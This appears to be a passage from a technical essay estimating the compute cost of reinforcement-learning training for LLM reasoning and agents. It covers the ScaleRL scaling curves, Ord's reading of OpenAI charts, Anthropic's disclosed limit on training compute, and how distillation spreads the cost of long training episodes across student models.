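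ReasonMaxxer's most striking result, matching the $103,000 run for $25, is less well supported. In these tests, the 32-billion-parameter model from Hu and colleagues scored 6.7 percent on AIME 2024 and 64.6 percent on MATH-500, compared with 48.1 and 92.2 percent in its developers' own tests. One likely reason is that *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* gave all Qwen2.5 models the same prompt instead of the one Hu and colleagues used in training. ReasonMaxxer's own model scored 11.7 percent on AIME 2024, far below the 48.1 percent that Hu and colleagues reported for theirs. Spending a few dollars can apparently achieve much of the gain on problems the base model already solves fairly often, but there is no sign that it produces long reasoning on hard ones.

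#### Rewards that carry no information

Gains on Qwen models warrant particular caution because some of these models improve even with random rewards. Nearly all the open reasoning runs above start from Qwen models, some of them already trained on R1's outputs. Part of such a run's budget may therefore go toward drawing out what the model had learned, or even memorized, in pretraining.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* warned in March 2025 that Qwen2.5 models might be unrepresentative, because their base versions follow instructions and check their own work before any reinforcement learning. It reported substantial gains for most of its ten base models, including some from other families, but longer answers didn't always come with more checking. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* tested two of the trained models and found that the same recipe, at a cost of about $600 per model, had raised Qwen2.5-7B's average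 across six benchmarks from 35.1 to 41.0 percent but left Mistral-7B's at about 5.5 percent.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorized many MATH-500 problems, so newer contests are a better check on the open runs. On AIME 2025, which took place after Qwen2.5's release, the 32-billion-parameter model from Hu and colleagues scored 36.0 percent, and Skywork's model of the same size scored 73.3 percent. Memorized answers can't account for those scores, but the scores don't show how much of the ability was new, since an informative reward can still work mainly by making a model use what it already knows. The most useful control for a budget comparison would be a second run with random rewards and the same number of episodes. The difference between the two runs would show how much the model had learned from the informative rewards.

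## Performance gained per unit of reinforcement-learning compute

A run's total compute and final score give one point on a curve of performance against compute. The rest of the curve shows how much another thousand GPU-hours would add, and whether longer episodes would use them better. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips to measure such curves. R1-Zero's run took about a quarter as many GPU-hours, on slower chips. Most of their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each of 48 problems per update. Every 100 updates, they tested the model on 1,000 problems kept out of training.

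### The ScaleRL curve

Khatri and colleagues fit the pass rate R on the test problems, after training compute C, with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate before training, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the eventual gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10% to 90% of the eventual gain takes 81^(1/B) times as much compute. The team's main recipe had B = 1.92, which gives a factor of about 10. In a joint run on mathematics and programming, the programming curve had B = 1.09, so the same progress would take about 56 times as much compute.

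The main recipe, ScaleRL, combines existing methods, including asynchronous generation, dropping groups in which every attempt got the same reward, and removing problems once the model solves them 90 percent of the time. Some choices change the performance ceiling. For example, computing the model's output probabilities at higher precision raised the fitted ceiling of an earlier version from 0.52 to 0.61. But removing one component at a time from the finished recipe hardly changed the ceiling and mainly affected efficiency. The team also warns that a method that looks better with little compute can end up worse with a lot.

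### How well early points predicted later ones

The longest run trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the points between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, and the second half of the run followed the extrapolation closely. The fitted curve had a ceiling of 64.5 percent. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, had a ceiling of 100 percent when fitted to the same points.

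These forecasts were easier than they look, because the runs had nearly levelled off by the last point in each fit. The fitted parameters give the share of the eventual gain that each model had already made:

| Run | End of the fitted range | Gain made by then | End of the run | Gain made by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, standard batch | 8,000 GPU-hours | 90% | 16,000 GPU-hours | 97% |
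| Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 16,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 98% |
| 8 billion parameters, larger batch | 50,000 | 93% | 100,000 | 98% |

Forecasting the last few percent of a gain helps a developer decide when to stop, but it doesn't show that the developer could estimate the ceiling from the first tenth of a run. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) argues that nobody can reliably identify the ceiling without a run that reaches the plateau, and fits a straight line against the logarithm of compute instead. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a curve with a ceiling and a straight line both fitted the observed points almost perfectly. Extrapolations from both predicted results well up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less reliably in coding and planning.

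### Longer episodes slowed learning and raised the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues normally limited answers to about 14,000 tokens, 12,000 for thinking and 2,000 for the solution. They then trained another copy of the model with a limit of about 32,000 tokens.

| Length limit | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14,000 tokens | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |

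With the longer limit, the model took 4.4 times as many GPU-hours to make half of its gain, but its fitted ceiling was 3.5 points higher, more than the 2-point margin the team found between repeated runs. The steepness B was practically the same.

C_mid isn't quite the right measure for comparing costs, because half of a larger gain is a higher score. A fairer comparison asks what each limit costs at the same pass rate. If the model starts at 30 percent (an assumed value), the two curves give:

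| Pass rate reached | GPU-hours at 14,000 tokens | GPU-hours at 32,000 tokens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 2,500 | 9,800 | 4.0 |
| 55% | 5,300 | 18,800 | 3.5 |
| 60% | 14,900 | 30,800 | 2.1 |
| 62% | Out of reach | 43,000 | – |

The slope of compute against length depends on the target pass rate. For this increase in the limit, the slope is about 1.7 at a target of 45 percent and 0.9 at 60 percent. Above 61 percent, the short limit cannot reach the target with any amount of compute. The curves cross at around 35,000 GPU-hours, though this point moves from 28,000 to 40,000 as the assumed starting pass rate falls from 40 to 20 percent.

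Most of the extra compute at the lower targets probably comes from each episode using more compute, rather than from needing more episodes. In the *TAILROLL* runs, doubling the length limit made each training step take 3.2 times as long. At that rate, going from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens would make each step take about four times as long, which is enough to account for the ratios in the first two rows. The number of episodes needed would then have stayed about the same, as Cotra's formula assumes and the two Skywork copies suggested. This is a rough inference, since the two projects used different chips, models and training software.

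I'd be cautious about crediting the higher ceiling to length alone.

A larger batch with the ordinary length limit produced almost the same curve, with a ceiling of 0.645 and a C_mid of 10,909, so longer episodes aren't the only change that makes training slower at first but better in the end. The test problems were the same at both length limits, so this experiment, like those on turn limits, measures only how much compute training takes when longer episodes are allowed.

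### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

ScaleRL's models were small, and outsiders have had to study frontier models using the charts that developers show at launches. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord starts with two graphs that OpenAI published with o1, which plot accuracy on AIME against training compute and against inference compute (the compute spent on answering). Both horizontal axes are logarithmic and cover about a hundredfold increase. Ord then checks the training slope against a later chart that continues through o3's training.

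| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100-fold | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| o1, reinforcement learning | 100-fold | 33% to 66% | 16.5 |
| o1 and o3, reinforcement learning | 10,000-fold | 26% to 88% | 15.5 |

Each tenfold increase in training compute improves performance about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so the same improvement takes about twice as many tenfold increases. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes two for inference and about four for training, which gives the 10,000-fold figure. Without rounding, the two training charts give about 4,300-fold and 7,400-fold.

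Ord looks for the same relationship between reinforcement learning and token use in other comparisons. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 matches o1's scores with about a third as many tokens. This is consistent with the rule, since half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale is about threefold. GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks, but this supports the rule only if GPT-5 had another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, and Ord infers that increase from the rule itself.

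The comparison with pretraining takes more steps and is less certain. Two earlier studies estimated that increasing training compute 100-fold improves performance about as much as increasing inference compute 1,000-fold. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, its compute would have to grow 1,000,000-fold to match the improvement that once separated one GPT generation from the next.

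These returns were still worthwhile while reinforcement learning used a small share of training compute, because even a tenfold increase barely raised the total. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more large increases before further scaling would add substantially to total compute.

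#### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning improves performance largely by letting models use longer outputs, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure. The slopes come from a few points on charts with no absolute compute figures. They also depend on the algorithm, and in Khatri and colleagues' comparison ScaleRL's curve rises more than twice as steeply as GRPO's. OpenAI had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning for o1 and o3, because it cost so little at the time. Some tasks are also beyond a model however long it thinks, so more inference cannot always substitute for training.

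According to the reply, the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability also falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over eight months, or fivefold at a yearly rate. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained on larger ones' outputs do unusually well on benchmarks, which may make the decline look faster than it is.

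Falling inference prices address Ord's concern about the cost of using these models. They are less directly relevant to training, although a model that solves a problem in an eighth of the tokens also has shorter training episodes.

Ord's line and the ScaleRL curve are hard to reconcile. With a starting pass rate of 30 percent, ScaleRL gains about 34 points per tenfold increase in compute at its steepest, twice Ord's rate, but it makes most of its gain within one tenfold increase and then levels off. The o1 and o3 points stay on a roughly straight line over four tenfold increases. Perhaps OpenAI kept raising the ceiling by changing the starting model, the problems, the method and the episode length. If so, Ord's slope describes gains across a series of training recipes, not the gain from running one recipe for longer.

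### Curves for agents

Khatri and colleagues left agent training to future work, and the studies that followed in 2026 give less tidy results. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that developers training agents have to treat the numbers of tasks, environments to do them in, and trajectories (recorded attempts) as separate quantities to predict how best to divide a budget. Cotra's formula has only one sample count, but two runs with equal counts could give very different results if one of them repeated the same few environments.

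*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained agents in Craftax, a survival game. The fitted laws were accurate, but the best performance attainable at each compute budget did not follow one straight line against the logarithm of compute throughout training. This is partly because an agent's data change as its behaviour changes, whereas a text corpus is fixed. A slope measured early in training may therefore be wrong for the next stage.

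The review *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) discusses the ScaleRL curve alongside a law from Tan and colleagues in which the rate of improvement depends on model size. It treats both as tools for interpreting results, not universal laws, because a higher score can come from a higher performance ceiling, faster progress toward the same ceiling, or a change in how the test measures success.

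### A ceiling on total training compute

If longer tasks needed steeply rising compute, the total training compute of the most capable models should reflect it. Developers rarely disclose that total, but Anthropic gave a limit for most of its 2026 models in December of that year. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) states that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new records.

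*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the figure includes reinforcement learning, citing a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. The word "most" allows exceptions. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov guesses that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP and that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 stayed below it. METR estimated the task-completion time horizon of Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours and that of Opus 4.6, released three months later, at about 12 hours. If Nesov is right, Anthropic trained a model with a horizon of about 12 hours using less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

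That is far below the level in Cotra's formula, which gives about a trillion samples for a model with 100 billion active parameters. At 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, 10²⁶ FLOP would allow only about 116 tokens per sample, or 39 subjective seconds. The average effective horizon would have to be shorter than 39 subjective seconds, even though the finished model can handle tasks that last most of a day. Cotra's short-horizon hypothesis allowed for this.

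We can infer much less about the slope from the ceiling. With full attention, 10²⁶ FLOP would be enough for about 14 million episodes of a million tokens each on the same 100-billion-parameter model. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run had 5.3 million episodes, so Anthropic could have trained on as many, each more than a hundred times as long, and stayed under the ceiling.

A steeper slope could also fit. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, with episodes of about 7,000 tokens, so a run that used the whole 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 7,000 times as large. The slope of compute against episode length could then be as high as 3.3 if the run's episodes averaged 100,000 tokens, or 1.8 if they averaged a million. Pretraining and a larger model would account for some of the increase in compute, but the disclosure rules out only the steepest relationships.

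### Why the totals can't isolate the horizon

Training compute can stay level while tasks get longer if other factors, such as training methods, improve. Suppose the length of task a model can do rises eightfold in a year while the compute for its training run stays the same. The underlying slope is that of log compute against log task length for a fixed set of methods. It would be about 0.5 if better methods made training three times as efficient over that year, 1 if they made it eight times as efficient, and about 1.4 if twenty times. The slope therefore can't be determined from total compute alone. Task length in METR's sense also need not track episode length.

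IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's McCandlish credits better algorithms, not only more compute, for much of the recent gain, and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan, also at Anthropic, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it did not limit the speed of its research.

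The loss figures partly separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of pretraining. The table lists them with the AECI, Anthropic's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks. A lower loss is better, but the two companies measured it on different text, so losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
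| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

From GPT-4o to o3, ability rose 22 points with almost no change in pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better pretrained model than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Most of the difference must come from what OpenAI did after pretraining, mainly reinforcement learning on long chains of thought. Figures for the compute used in each step are missing, so the 22-point gain can't be expressed per unit of compute.

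Pretraining also began to improve quickly in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early in the year than it did from 2022 to 2025. Anthropic's fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* finds that a model's pretraining loss predicts its score after reinforcement learning better than its score before. If a 2026 model learns long tasks from few episodes, its pretraining may be the reason.

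The timing of recent progress is weak evidence that the move to long episodes didn't slow it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its capabilities index to April 2024 and a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. In a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the LessWrong writer nostalgebraist argues that the pace of progress doubled separately at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, which the industry-wide trend obscures, and suggests that both doublings mark the start of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. A single doubling at each company would also be consistent with Ord's account, in which the early gains took little compute only because so little had gone into this training before.

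Like the published budgets of single runs, Anthropic's limit leaves out the compute used to find a recipe. At a third of an H800's peak speed and $2 per GPU-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $170 million. If all of it were reinforcement learning at R1-Zero's much lower efficiency, it would cost about $1.4 billion. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Much of that goes to serving customers, but it also pays for experiments, synthetic data and abandoned runs. If long episodes make those more expensive, Anthropic's cost of reaching a longer horizon could be rising steeply without appearing in the total for any released model.

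## Distillation as a way to share the cost of long episodes

A developer can train one model on long episodes and then use distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs or token probabilities of a teacher model, to pass its abilities to others. Several of the open runs described earlier, including DeepScaleR, started from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. How much a developer saves depends on the cost of distillation and on how much of the teacher's ability the student acquires.

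### Finished texts and scored attempts

In off-policy distillation, the teacher works through a set of tasks and the student learns to reproduce the resulting texts token by token. Any number of students can use the same texts, and the training needs no rewards or sandboxes. But the student is trained only on situations the teacher reached, so if it later misreads a file in a way the teacher never would, its training doesn't cover what to do next.

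In on-policy distillation, the student attempts the task itself. The teacher then reads the attempt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) uses these probabilities in place of a reward. For a task x, the advantage of the token y at position t is

A(t) = log π_T(y | x, earlier tokens) − log π_S(y | x, earlier tokens)

where π_T and π_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give that token. If the student wrote a token it considered 50 percent likely and the teacher puts it at 5 percent, the advantage is log 0.1, or −2.3. If the teacher puts it at 90 percent, the advantage is +0.59. Averaged over the student's choices, the advantage is minus the "reverse KL divergence" between the two models, which is zero only when their probabilities match.

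A 10,000-token attempt therefore gets 10,000 separate scores, whereas an outcome reward gives every token the same score. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and doesn't account for melting. The tokens that begin the mistaken lines of reasoning get the heaviest penalties. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because it follows predictably from the earlier tokens.

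Each score affects only its own token, so a longer attempt doesn't add the noise from misplaced credit that Hilton and colleagues measured. In Cotra's terms, the effective horizon shrinks to about one token. The trainer can also score an unfinished attempt.

The student still has to generate its own attempts, though, and this takes most of the training time in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026). Scoring with three frozen models instead of one therefore makes each training step only 20 percent longer. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) points out that student agents also need a live environment to act in, which training on recorded texts avoids.

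### What copying costs in mathematics

DeepSeek tried both routes on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. One copy went through the reinforcement learning run of over 10,000 steps described earlier. The other had only supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 samples from R1. The scores, from *DeepSeek-R1*, are:

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
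| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

For even smaller models, reinforcement learning may not be a workable alternative to distillation. DeepSeek's early runs on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 55.5 percent on AIME.

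The *Qwen3 Technical Report* puts a price on the difference. Six smaller Qwen3 models learned from two larger ones, first from finished texts and then on-policy. The Qwen team also compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning as the second phase:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours for the second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Finished texts only | 55.0% | – |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
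| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

Reinforcement learning took about 1,400 GPU-hours per point gained, and on-policy distillation took about 93. The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher.

Thinking Machines repeated the distillation approach with Qwen3-8B-Base. Fine-tuning on 400,000 teacher-written answers brought the model to 60 percent on AIME 2024, and 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70 percent. By extrapolation, fine-tuning alone would have needed about 2 million answers to reach 70 percent. On-policy distillation used about a thirtieth of the compute needed to generate and train on the extra answers, or a ninth if the answers already existed.

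That saving applies only to the last ten points. The first 400,000 answers took about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP to generate and train on, seven times as much as the on-policy stage. Counted from the base model, training on finished texts alone takes about 4.4 times as much compute as the combined route. The order of the phases also affects the result. According to an author comment on *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), on-policy distillation takes far more compute per sample than fine-tuning, but doing both reaches a higher ceiling than on-policy distillation alone.

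Thinking Machines also compared the compute needed to learn a skill by reinforcement learning and by distillation. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then distilled the trained model into a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched the trained model's performance in fewer than 10 steps. Because distillation also worked with smaller batches and shorter answers, it took 50 to 100 times less compute.

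The teacher and student had the same architecture and starting weights, so the gap is a fair measure of how much compute the search used. Thinking Machines conclude that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to try out strategies and comparatively little to store the one that works. The shared starting point also makes this close to a best case for distillation.

### Dividing one bill among many students

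Let R be the cost of training the teacher, d the cost of distilling it into one student, and s the cost of giving one such student its own reinforcement learning run. For m students, the totals are

one teacher and m students: R + m × d

m separate runs: m × s

The shared route is cheaper when

m > R / (s − d)

If the teacher costs no more than a separate run (R = s) and distillation costs a tenth as much, the break-even point is 1.1, so two students are enough. Teachers are usually larger than their students, however. Suppose that s and d are Qwen's 17,920 and 1,800 GPU-hours and that the teacher costs ten times as much as a separate run, or 179,200. The break-even point is then 11.1 students:

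| Students | Separate runs (GPU-hours) | One teacher and distillation | Shared cost per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,920 | 181,000 | 181,000 |
| 6 | 107,520 | 190,000 | 31,667 |
| 12 | 215,040 | 200,800 | 16,733 |
| 100 | 1,792,000 | 359,200 | 3,592 |

A developer that would have trained the teacher anyway to sell it starts saving with the first student. The comparison also assumes that both routes produce equally good students, but in Qwen's and DeepSeek's tests the distilled students were better.

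Sharing a teacher among more students can also make the cost per student rise less steeply with episode length. Suppose that making episodes ten times as long makes reinforcement learning cost 30 times as much (a slope of about 1.5) and distillation ten times as much. With 100 students, the cost per student rises 20-fold. With 1,000 students, it rises only about 12-fold, because distillation makes up most of that cost. The teacher's cost still rises 30-fold, and someone has to pay it before distillation can begin.

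### Merging nine models into one

Distillation can also combine several teachers in one student. *Kimi K3* began with supervised fine-tuning, branched into the nine reinforcement learning runs described earlier, and ended with multi-teacher on-policy distillation. In this method, the student attempts tasks from every domain and the teacher for each domain scores the attempts. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives a version of the advantage that keeps some of the ordinary reward:

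A(t) = log (π_domain / π_S) + α × outcome advantage

The first term pulls the student towards the teacher for that domain. The second term, weighted by α, rewards success, so training can still move the student away from the teacher where the teacher is wrong.

Other developers have adopted the same design. DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining a pool of specialist models into one 250-billion-parameter model.

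Moonshot paid for nine runs and a merging step to release one model, so merging didn't spread the cost over several products. It did let Moonshot train each branch on its own tasks and with its own token budget, without balancing everything in one run. If the merging step cost a tenth as much as one branch, it would add only about 1 percent to the total.

Merging the teachers may not require on-policy training. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned distillation from recorded texts works as well as on-policy training, and that combining the teachers' weights without further training recovers most of the gains.

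The branches can also interfere with one another. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) found in *Every Coin Has Two Sides* that a teacher scoring only mathematics problems also changed the student's performance in programming and science. When several teachers share a student, changing the mix of tasks therefore improves some skills and worsens others.

### Demonstrations of long agent tasks

For agents, a long demonstration can replace many attempts. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (Zou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents TerminalHorizon, a system that generates long command-line tasks from real professional problems. An independent agent tries each draft task. If the supplied files already contain part of the solution, such as a function the agent was meant to write, the system rebuilds the task so that the agent has to do that part itself. It then extends finished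 tasks with new requirements that depend on earlier results.

The team made 1,535 environments and had DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempt each one twice. After filtering, 2,852 attempts remained, averaging 52.8 turns. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on them gave:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 41.6% | 55.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 46.8% | 60.7% |
| AutomationBench (office automation) | 5.5% | 17.2% |
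| VitaBench (everyday services) | 20.5% | 31.8% |

Training the student took little compute. Even if every demonstration had filled the maximum length of 262,144 tokens, three passes through the data would have taken about 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, not counting attention. That is at most 3 percent of the compute used for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. The estimate excludes the teacher's training, the attempts at draft tasks and the work of building the environments.

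Models may also learn more per turn from long demonstrations than from short ones. RST-27B, which has the same base model, reached 49.4 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training on 327,200 demonstrations. In Zou and colleagues' tests, RST's tasks took about 11 turns each. At that length, its training data would contain about 3.5 million turns, 23 times as many as TerminalHorizon's 150,000. But the two data sets differ in their tasks, and Dang and colleagues found that the benefit of longer excerpts levelled off at 12,000 tokens. A third model trained on truncated versions of TerminalHorizon's demonstrations would make the comparison stronger.

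Many of the demonstrations probably ended in failure. The teacher passed half of a sample of 100 tasks, yet the filters kept 93 percent of all attempts. If the same pass rate held throughout, at least 46 percent of the training data came from failed attempts. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that in on-policy distillation for mathematics, problems the teacher never solved were as useful as those it always solved. In both cases the student seems to learn a way of working, which doesn't depend on the final answer being correct.

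#### Learning from actions alone

Companies that sell access to the strongest models usually hide the chain of thought, partly to prevent distillation. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) tested whether a student model can learn from the visible actions alone. They left the reasoning section of every demonstration empty and trained the student only on the commands that followed. At test time, the student generated its own reasoning before each action.

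The tasks came from AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. The teacher attempted each of 90 training tasks three times, so a student learned from only 270 episodes. A second version added a short summary of the teacher's reasoning before each action.

| Student and teacher | Before | Actions only | Actions and summaries | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, from Qwen3.6-27B | 7.3% | 17.9% | 34.5% | 60.7% |
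| Qwen3-32B, from Qwen3.6-27B | 11.5% | 25.4% | 29.8% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, from GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.3% | 35.1% | 48.2% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, from GPT-5.6 Luna | 11.5% | 44.4% | 59.1% | 89.3% |

Qwen3-4B reached 29.2 percent when trained on the open teacher's full reasoning, less than when trained on summaries. A small model can apparently learn a stronger model's actions without imitating its reasoning. Other researchers have attributed failures on long tasks to execution rather than reasoning, which would explain why so much of the benefit comes from the actions.

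The students remain far less reliable than their teachers. AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, and a stricter score counts a scenario only if the agent completes every task in it. On this score, the best student reached 33.9 percent and its teacher, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached 82.1 percent. The student's success rate was about two thirds of the teacher's on single tasks but only about two fifths on whole scenarios.

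### What students lose

Small departures from the teacher's behavior add up over a long task. A student that strays from the situations in its training texts once every 100 turns on average would almost never get through a 500-turn task without straying. On-policy distillation should help, because the student trains on its own mistakes, but the teacher's scores are useful only if the teacher can handle the situations the student reaches.

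Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States*, found that ordinary on-policy distillation often fails for agents. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-32B as the teacher, and compared this approach with one in which the student acts for 5 or 10 turns and the teacher then takes over for up to 5. The student learns from the teacher's turns, so it sees how to recover and not only what went wrong.

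| Simulated task | Before | On-policy distillation | Teacher takes over | Teacher alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores) | 19.4% | 22.3% | 40.0% | 52.1% |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | 23.0% | 29.5% | 55.3% | 85.5% |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 0.1% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 15.6% |

On-policy distillation can also make episodes longer. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Muted Distillation*, trained Qwen3.5-4B to answer questions from a large archive of US Treasury bulletins, with a 397-billion-parameter teacher:

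| Training | Accuracy | Tokens written per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 24,400 |
| Imitating the teacher's texts | 30.1% | 30,700 |
| On-policy distillation | 35.0% | 36,000 |
| The same, with the student's reasoning hidden from the teacher | 37.7% | 15,600 |
| Reinforcement learning | 42.4% | 13,300 |
| Teacher | 50.9% | 19,900 |

A teacher model that reads another model's half-finished reasoning tends to extend it, using more words such as "wait" and "hmm", and the student learns to do the same. Hiding the reasoning from the teacher solved this, but reinforcement learning still produced the most accurate student and the shortest episodes. The advantage of distillation in the mathematics experiments therefore doesn't carry over to every agent task, although on a set of spreadsheet tasks the hidden-reasoning method did beat reinforcement learning, 60.3 to 57.7 percent.

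A student can outscore its teacher. With the reasoning hidden, a 27-billion-parameter student beat the teacher by 3.0 points on the Treasury questions and 1.5 on the spreadsheets, each at its best checkpoint. But these are small margins on tasks the teacher could already do. Even after its own success with distillation, DeepSeek thought that going beyond human intelligence might require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

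How far a skill transfers depends on whether the teacher and student are related. Li and colleagues trained students on single mathematics problems and tested them on chains of linked problems. The student came close to the teacher's accuracy on the chains when both descended from the same base model. A 7-billion-parameter student gained almost nothing on the chains from an unrelated teacher, even though that teacher was stronger than the related one.

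A student related to its teacher may not need long episodes at all, so d could stay nearly flat as the teacher's episodes get longer. If the models are unrelated, d may also have to include practice on long episodes. A company with one family of models can share the cost of a long run more widely than the number of possible students outside the company would suggest.

### Budgets that leave out the teacher

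A published budget for a distilled model usually covers d and leaves out R, as DeepScaleR's budget left out the training of R1. In the example with a 179,200-hour teacher, a student's budget would list 1,800 GPU-hours, about 1 percent of the compute used to find the skill and copy it once. A team that buys demonstrations from a commercial model may pay a little of R through the price, but the budget doesn't separate that share from the cost of generating the text.

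Counting only the student's training compute can reverse the apparent effect of episode length. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000-token episodes for 100,000 GPU-hours. It later trains a teacher on 100,000-token episodes for 1.5 million GPU-hours and releases a student distilled from it, which took another 15,000 GPU-hours. A chart of the two released models would show compute falling by 85 percent as episodes became ten times as long, a slope of about −0.8. But training on the longer episodes took 15 times as much compute, a slope of about 1.2.

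Adding all of R to every student's training cost would also be wrong, because each student's share is only a thousandth of R when a teacher has a thousand students. A developer can't know that share when publishing a budget, because R1's open weights let anyone train another student later.
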